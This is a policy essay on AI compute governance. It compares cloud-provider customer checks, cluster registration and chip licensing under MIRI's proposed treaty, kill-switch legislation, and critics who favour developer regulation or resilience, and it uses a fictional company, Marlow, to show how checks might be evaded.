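Marlow, an imaginary company, wants to train a large model on H100 chips under a scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Egan estimate that reaching the threshold would take 48,000 of these chips 60 days running at 40 percent of their top speed, or 2.88 million chip-days.

Marlow begins by renting 4,000 chips for 120 days. This uses a sixth of the threshold, and the provider makes only its usual checks. Marlow then asks for 24,000 chips. If Marlow signed a one-year contract, the provider could see that it would pass the threshold, and would check Marlow before switching on the machines. But Marlow rents month by month, so the contract doesn't show how much it will eventually use.

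The larger cluster uses another 1/120 of the threshold every day. After 40 days Marlow reaches 50 percent, and the provider asks for its documents. They show that a foreign holding company owns most of Marlow, but not who owns the holding company. The provider treats this as high-risk and reports it to the Commerce Department. On day 76 Marlow reaches 80 percent, and the provider warns that it will end the service at the threshold unless Marlow names the owner. Marlow eventually names the owner, who is on the Entity List, and Marlow has no licence. On day 100 the provider locks the account and records the refusal.

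By then Marlow has a model trained with almost 10²⁶ FLOP, and it can take the weights elsewhere unless the provider has stopped it from copying them. Refusing service at the threshold only prevents further training. The provider would have achieved much more by acting on its suspicions on day 40. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could limit a customer's compute while they investigate, which would have given Marlow a good reason to send its documents quickly.

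Larger clusters leave less time for all this. On 220,000 of the same chips, a customer could reach the threshold in 13 days. A provider renting out a cluster that big would have to finish its checks before the customer started.

Marlow could also have divided its work among several providers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. If it had split the training equally among three, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, none of them would have seen it reach even the first warning level. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of a customer's computing as well as the total, since using 24,000 chips would attract attention within a day.

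Providers could also compare customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest *private set intersection*, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing the rest. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what it allows. The comparison would only work if Marlow used the same name with every provider or if the providers had correctly identified its owners.

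### Renting chips to a rival instead of banning their sale

Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. When Egan and Heim wrote, Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips through the cloud, and some members of Congress wanted to ban that too. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban, arguing that the US would have more control over a foreign developer that rented American machines than over one that owned its chips.

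Heim and Egan compare what a government can control in each case:

| What a government wants to control | After selling a chip | While renting it out |
|---|---|---|
| Which country gets access | The first destination, but not later resale | Yes, if the provider checks its customers well |
| Who uses it | Only the first buyer | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| What it is used for | No control | Partly, since the provider knows the scale of use |
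| Changing its mind later | No control | Can reduce or end access at any time |

A chip ban has to treat every buyer in a country alike, because a harmless buyer can pass the chips on. A few chips in a Chinese university pose little danger, but someone could combine them with thousands of others. If chips were rented instead, the US could let the university use them and refuse an army laboratory. It could also start with few restrictions and tighten them if new models turned out to be dangerous. Egan and Heim proposed initially refusing above-threshold compute only to organisations on the Entity List.

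They also make a commercial argument. If Chinese developers could rent American chips, they would have less reason to pay for Chinese ones, and the US would keep the revenue and the ability to cut off their access. A general ban might push them towards Chinese suppliers or towards cloud companies in countries with looser rules. They give no figures to support this prediction.

The case for renting depends a good deal on refusing service in time. A government can end a customer's access, but it can't take back a model that the customer has already trained. Smaller rentals can also help a rival, since a Chinese developer could run its routine work on American machines and save its own chips for training. Heim and Egan recognise this, and recommend that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers supply to each region. A sudden rise in small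 rentals from China would justify a closer look.

### Licences for data centres, and four jobs for their operators

Microsoft had proposed customer checks some months before Egan and Heim did. In its May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI*, it called for a new regulator to license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that trained or ran them. To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and safety, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. It might also have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

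Developers would have to "know the cloud", which meant using only licensed data centres. They could choose between several suppliers or qualify for a licence of their own. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee as Microsoft's president, added these duties to a plan called "KY3C", for knowing one's customer, cloud and content. (The last part involved labelling AI-generated images and video.)

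In the version of Microsoft's customer checks that Smith described, a cloud operator would check the people using a finished model, at least for sensitive uses. Egan and Heim would have the operator check the company renting chips to build the model. A government could adopt both checks, but checking only the developer wouldn't catch a fraudster who opened an account with a respectable AI service.

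In an interview described by the United States Studies Centre, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, said cloud providers could go further and do "know your process" screening to find out what kind of algorithm a customer was running. They would need much more information about the customer's work than a bill provides.

Microsoft's support carries some weight because the company would have to do the checking. But it also had the money and staff to meet licensing standards that a small competitor might struggle with. It had also built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which would have needed a licence under the same regime. Egan and Heim welcomed Microsoft's goodwill and warned that a regulator would need outside experts to avoid depending on the industry's advice.

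Heim and colleagues later described four jobs that a provider could do for a regulator:

- As a *securer*, it protects models from theft, for example by keeping one customer's machines isolated from another's.
- As a *record keeper*, it stores each customer's chip-hours alongside its legal identity, so that investigators can trace who trained a model after an accident.
- As a *verifier*, it checks what customers claim, for example by comparing a customer's declared training run with the compute it actually used.
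- As an *enforcer*, it refuses to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

These jobs differ a lot in difficulty. Providers already keep most of the records and can close accounts. Their usual security would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not a well-funded team working for a foreign state. A provider can't currently block one particular model while leaving the rest of a customer's work alone unless it can see the customer's code or data. How far a provider can verify what a customer is running is a separate technical question, studied through experiments.

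Heim and colleagues also separate finding a violation from punishing it. A provider might cut off a customer on police evidence, even if it had noticed nothing itself. Or it might notice something odd and leave the decision to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers protect privacy by keeping most information to themselves and reporting it only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

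### What the plan leaves to others

Neither group of researchers claims that customer checks could replace rules for AI developers. A provider can confirm that a developer has reported a training run, but someone must first require the report and decide what counts as a safe model. The four jobs are ways to enforce such rules. Heim and colleagues describe their paper as a conceptual model and say that parts of it need more research before any government could put them into law.

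They also leave most customers out. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small specialised models, including some that have already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these models would overwhelm the regulator with reports about harmless projects.

Companies that supply their own compute are a harder case because they account for a large share of frontier AI. Heim and colleagues insist on including them, but a company that checks itself has a strong incentive to find nothing wrong. A provider that has invested in its customer has the same incentive to a lesser degree. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a registry of who owns advanced chips. For companies that supply their own compute, the "customer check" therefore becomes direct regulation of the developer, without most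 of the advantage of an independent intermediary.

Finally, other countries would have to join. If only the US required checks, customers who disliked them could rent elsewhere, and providers might move ownership of their foreign data centres to companies outside American control. Supporters want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. The US and its allies could also refuse advanced chips to countries that didn't take part.

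Heim and colleagues see two problems with this. Some governments might keep their rules loose to attract business, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Withholding chips works only while the US and its partners make the best ones, and doing it often would give other countries more reason to develop their own.

### How supporters have revised the proposal since 2025

Some later proposals are much stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes customer checks part of a worldwide system for pausing AI development. All large providers would have to refuse unverified users any compute above a threshold, and regulators would inspect the providers' records, usage logs and system settings. The paper treats the success of customer checks in finance as a strong precedent, but there is only weak evidence that those checks have reduced money laundering.

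In Washington, the argument has moved towards competition with China. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, supports a bill that would extend export controls on chips to cover renting them remotely. The article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that providers could obey such a law only if they knew who their customers were. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The article responds to critics who fear surveillance by saying that providers would tell the government who their customers are, but not share the content of their work.

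In 2023, Egan and Heim wanted to let most Chinese customers keep renting compute so that the US could watch them and restrict them later if necessary. Many of the same checks would now help to keep those customers out. A refused customer would have more reason to hide its identity, so the ownership checks would have to be better than in the original plan.

The checks could also cover inference, which Egan and Heim left aside. A developer can now get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each question, so counting only the compute used in training misses part of what makes a system capable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses having providers look for unusual patterns of inference, such as a customer using huge amounts of compute to search software for security holes. According to the paper, such use is unlikely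 to stand out from ordinary heavy use for long, and monitoring on the necessary scale may not be legal or commercially realistic.

*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that watching individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy far more than measuring a training run. It concludes from earlier research that rules for intermediaries are necessary but not enough, partly because people can run capable downloadable models without using a big cloud company.

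The most practical revision deals with customers who spread their work around. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate every customer's compute with one formula:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer actually achieves. For Marlow's last 100 days, with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.4, this gives

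10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 24,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Its first 120 days bring the total to about 10²⁶. If the provider had assumed a utilisation of 0.2, it would have recorded half that total and let Marlow continue, so regulators would need to say how providers should measure utilisation.

Providers would send the totals twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors, and would tell one another about customers who might be splitting their work. An auditor who added up the reports could discover that Marlow had used three providers. But the larger part of Marlow's training took only 100 days, so it could easily have finished before the next report was due.

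## The case for registering all large clusters and being able to shut them down

In the example above, the provider refused to serve Marlow only when Marlow had almost finished training its model. Some researchers think a single failure like this could be catastrophic, and that governments need to know where every large cluster is and be able to shut it down. The most detailed plan is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. It proposes a treaty, led by the US and China, that would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

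Artificial superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals, and that one with other goals could kill everyone. Many experts put the risk of extinction lower, at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10 percent is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology.

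If they are right, a customer check that usually works isn't good enough. Suppose five providers supplied all the world's large clusters, and each had a 1 percent chance every year of letting a catastrophic training run through. Over 20 years they would have 100 chances to fail, like the 100 parties in the earlier calculation, and a 37 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues also don't want anyone to train a very large model, and customer checks would still allow approved customers to do so.

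Supporters of registration want to act before training because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Once a dangerous model exists, authorities also have to police how people use it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

### What the agreement would allow and forbid

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. Many of those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and nobody can recall published weights.

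Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size is also slow by the standards of AI development. The table uses Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumption that each chip runs at half its top speed with 8-bit numbers, and applies it to a second cluster with about as many chips as Colossus 1.

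| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 220,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed above this level | 7.3 days | 46 seconds |
| 10²⁴ | Banned above this level | 2 years | 77 minutes |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | 6 years | 4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model | 10 years | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold that Heim and Egan backed for customer checks | 200 years | 5 days |

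Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban just below models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. The leading models were already well above it, since GPT-4 had taken roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The gap has probably grown a lot. The compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that has continued since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs now take around 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the proposed limit, though developers publish too little to check this. Marlow would have broken the ban on the eighth day of its first, smaller rental, when its provider was still making only routine checks.

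People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be much smaller. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on faster AI chips, and on decentralised training, which could move large runs out of the registered data centres. Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

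### What a data-centre operator would have to do

Each country would have 120 days to gather its large clusters into declared data centres and send a register of them to an international technical body. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. An operator with 2,000 H100s would have to supply the chips' location, serial numbers and connections. To move any of them, the operator would need approval and would have to give at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction.

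Governments wouldn't have to take ownership of the chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, but a university laboratory with 24 H100s might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Many researchers already use rented computers remotely.

The operator would declare what its chips were doing. Inspectors could check this against the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell whether the chips were doing something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off. This reverses the default in Egan and Heim's scheme, where a provider serves a customer unless it finds a problem.

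A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would face further requirements. The technical body would get supervised access to all the code and training data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

### Registers, location checks and chip licences

Much of this wouldn't need new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of various measures as high (no technical obstacle), medium (significant work remains) or low (no working prototype).

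| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Monitoring data centres continuously | High |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Location checks built into chips | Low |
| Limits on use built into chips | Low |

A measure can be rated highly even if no government is using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by developers.

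New chips would be fairly easy to register, since inspectors could record most of them as they left TSMC's factories, but chips already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether agencies could find 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. This gap is serious because, on their assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. For clusters of that size, the register would depend heavily on sales records, whistleblowers and the owners' honesty.

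Location checks could help inspectors notice when a registered chip had moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check could reveal that somebody had smuggled the chip to another continent, but not which building it was in. Owners of existing chips could also avoid the check by refusing to install the software it needs.

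A chip licence would work like a prepaid electricity meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits on the chip track an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew it, the chip produces a random number and the authority sends back a digitally signed licence for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Without a valid licence, the circuits block essential parts of the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

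Chip licences would have to be short for the authority to stop a large cluster in time. If 10,000 H100s had 30 days left on their licences when the authority stopped renewing them, they could still do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times the banned amount of 10²⁴. To keep the cluster below that limit, the authority could license each chip for only about 28 hours of work at a time. A fault in the licensing system could then shut down every ordinary AI service in the world within about a day.

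No such licence system is ready. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but they are for finding faults and aren't secure against an owner who wants to falsify the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, plus another 4 years before enough chips had them. Until then, an agreement would depend on inspectors and cameras.

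*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines limits built into chips with a global register and production controls, and calls the result a "Compute Pause Button". To account for better algorithms, it would revise the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), offered a draft treaty partly modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

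Barnett and colleagues also consider the simpler plan of stopping AI chip production. There are only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and rival countries could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check that they were closed. This avoids most of the difficulty of finding out what chips are being used for, but it leaves all existing chips running, including those in clusters that could already exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in little more than an hour.

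### Whether countries would agree, and what they would give up

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever won the race to superintelligence "wins" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that the two countries could then bring in most others by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. This explains how an agreement might spread once the US and China wanted one, but gives little reason to expect that they will. The US could not achieve much alone either, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months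 before a Chinese company caught up.

A country could also sign the agreement and later break it openly. It would already have the chips, so other countries might have little time to react. Scher and colleagues considered having all AI chips destroyed, which could force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Instead they would limit chip production and, if pressure failed, let countries use other means to disrupt the defector's AI project. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the main models for their agreement, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, even one comparable failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

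Another objection is that the limit of 16 chips would restrict ordinary research. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Scher and colleagues reply that hobbyists rarely own that many chips, that owners could still use their chips remotely, and that the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that wants to analyse scans, but it doesn't help a computer scientist looking for better ways to train general-purpose models, because the agreement is meant to stop that work. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no alternative.

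They also concede that authoritarian governments could abuse a system for monitoring computers and tracking researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight, and argue that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps ten people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would compare the agreement with ordinary regulation and find the agreement far more dangerous.

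Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues focused on training because it wasn't clear that the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agreement signed now might also have to restrict what existing models do. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be to monitor.

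### Pauses and kill switches in Congress and Parliament

The bill in the US Congress closest to this position is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill's limit is ten times the one in Scher and colleagues' ban.

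According to its summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years and directs the US government to seek international agreements. The summary doesn't mention a register of chips or clusters. Without one, the department would have trouble finding a developer that ignored the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In March, Sanders (2026), in *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, had proposed halting data center construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Like a ban on making chips, that would slow the growth of compute without affecting existing clusters.

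The proposed AI Kill Switch Act covers only the power to shut systems down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). It would cover models developed with more than $100 million of compute, if the company that offers them to others earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after a serious incident (Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

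The duty falls on AI companies, not on data-centre operators as such. The bill also appears not to cover a developer that keeps a powerful model entirely to itself, one of the cases that most worry MIRI.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the British government take powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties backed it. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

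A clause in the same bill would require data-centre operators to give regulators details such as their names. A minister defended the clause in committee as a way to monitor cyber security (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026)). Officials would need these details to know whom to call in an emergency. To decide which data centres to shut down, they would also need to know which ones held large numbers of AI chips and what those chips were running.

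## The case for regulating developers and uses, and for strengthening defences

A register of clusters would show where the chips are, and a cloud bill shows how long a customer used them. Neither shows whether the finished model could help somebody make a virus, or whether it deceives its users. Several groups of critics therefore think governments should put their main controls elsewhere, though they disagree about where.

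### Regulating the company that builds the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier AI. *Entity-based* regulation imposes duties on a company because of its size or spending, regardless of the properties of any one model. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

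Some advocates of regulating AI developers compare them with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory. They supervise a whole bank because bad management can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI developer keeps changing its models after release, and some serious risks come from its conduct. It might guard a new training method so carelessly that a foreign government stole it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotaged its safety systems. It might also own a powerful model that lacks information about dangerous pathogens and a weaker one that contains it, and create a danger by using them together.

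Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss compute providers, but their reasoning is a strong argument against relying on them. The developer can test its model, question the staff who trained it and read its own security logs. The provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, which gives it little basis for supervising the developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think compute thresholds for models will be hard to apply. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the total includes compute spent on generating artificial training data or on failed runs. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a more efficient model that is below the threshold but was designed by a model above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect different US states to answer them differently. A customer check avoids most of this difficulty because a provider's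 meter counts every chip-hour, but it causes some false alarms.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, imposes duties on AI developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

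Every covered developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The large developers must also publish a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, and say whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports go on the developer's website, whereas similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go to regulators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

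Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The public therefore relies largely on what developers report about themselves, and employees are the main check on those reports.

SB 53 mixes the two approaches, using a model's training compute to determine who is covered and a company's revenue to determine how much it must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But somebody still has to decide when a model has been "substantially" modified. Ball and Ramakrishnan had hoped to avoid that question by making companies report at regular intervals and whenever they made a decision likely to add major capabilities or risks.

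Supporters of compute controls would point to Marlow, the imaginary company with a hidden owner, which a provider's check would have reached on day 40. If Marlow had little revenue, it would owe only SB 53's lighter duties even after passing 10²⁶ FLOP. It might escape the Carnegie proposal altogether. Heim and Egan put the cost of a run that size at $350 million or more in 2023, so Marlow could have paid for it and spent another $600 million on research without its total spending reaching $1 billion.

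Ball and Ramakrishnan consider companies that split their spending among subsidiaries. They argue that courts already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This is convincing for a famous developer, but a court can't treat companies as one if it can't identify their common owner. Customer checks are meant to identify that owner.

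Providers could also help regulators oversee well-known developers. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, so a regulator could compare their declared spending with their suppliers' bills. If a developer ignored a regulator's order, its suppliers could restrict or end its access while the legal dispute continued, as Heim and Egan note in their case for renting out chips.

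Supervising the leading companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem, and suggest a huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

### Protecting the places where harm occurs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would start with that kind of protection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm, and to build it before the harm occurs.

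One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get into a company's systems. The attacker might use AI to search social media for targets and write a persuasive message to each. The model can't distinguish a criminal's request from a marketing department's, because the plan exists only in the attacker's own software. A compute provider has even less context than the model, since it sees neither the message nor the victim. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

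Narayanan and Kapoor use *nonproliferation* for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies will become harder to enforce because many organisations already know how to train capable models, rich states can easily afford to do so, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same control.

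They also think that such a regime is fragile. If a model's weights leak, or a hostile state learns to train its own model, a government that had relied on restriction would have few other defences ready. Restriction also reduces the number of models on the market. When thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, much as computer worms spread through machines running Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

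Part of their objection is that it isn't legitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't accept estimates like the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues use to argue for their treaty, because nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, the way a car insurer calculates the risk of an accident. They concede that some of their own proposals, including support for models with published weights, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They want governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

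In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan are more specific about what they would accept. They call chip export controls a "modest" intervention and think that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions can't gain more than a few months. They most strongly criticise measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who aren't responsible for them, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. Any gatekeeper duty burdens somebody other than the wrongdoer, but a narrow customer check that a legislature had debated and passed would have gone through ordinary lawmaking, unlike a president's emergency order.

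They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. This admission is awkward for their own case, because a resilience programme can't protect hospitals if Congress never funds it.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Supporters of compute controls can reply that advanced chips are rather like one, because so few companies can make them. The comparison is weaker once a model has been trained, because the model can be copied, while every bomb needs its own uranium. Control over chips is therefore better at delaying the first dangerous model than at stopping its spread.

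Such control may not last, either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that hardware is easier for officials to deal with than software, but argues that each new control gives rival countries another reason to build their own supply. He thinks they will inevitably succeed. At the end of 2025 they still had far to go. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had been falling.

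Defences near the point of harm can also have bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which relies on suppliers that proved easy to fool in the influenza test. So resilience adds more gatekeepers, closer to the harm, where they can see more of what they are supposed to stop.

The value of delaying attackers' access to a new model by a few months depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose the model can break into 10,000 hospital computer systems, and technicians can repair 1,000 of them a month. If attackers get the model immediately, all 10,000 systems are exposed. If customer checks and other restrictions delay them by four months, technicians can repair 4,000 systems first, leaving 6,000 exposed. If nobody repairs anything during the delay, all 10,000 will still be exposed when attackers get the model.

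### Whether AI can be separated from other computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks AI computing should not be treated as separate from other computing. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "AI" is a label for many different machine-learning applications that all run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He matched five proposals for governing AI to those four elements and concluded that a government would have to control all four, which would mean "total control of distributed computing". An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), warns of harm to free expression, open competition and experiment, and notes that no state has authority over the whole system.

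His research group renewed the argument in June 2026, after Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, and that inventing ways to verify a pause doesn't solve this. The group had learned this from its own efforts to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It also expects that a pause that did work would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". (ICT is information and communications technology.)

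MIRI's draft treaty closely fits Mueller's prediction and covers all four of his elements. It begins with chips, but it also lets inspectors slow the connections between them, gives officials access to training data, and limits medium-sized training runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues added the other measures because they expected developers to get round a limit on chips alone.

The customer checks that Egan and Heim propose are much narrower. Millions of people and firms use distributed computing, but very few rent 24,000 linked AI chips, and a provider can identify them without looking at anybody else's work. So some forms of compute governance don't require control of computing in general.

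Mueller's objection gets stronger if regulators lower their thresholds. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, then within about four years as few as 16 H100s could be enough to build a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. A regulator that wanted to keep checking everyone able to build such a model would then have to check a great many ordinary businesses. Supporters can avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier advances and leaving older capabilities to other defences, but compute checks would then only delay the spread of any particular capability.

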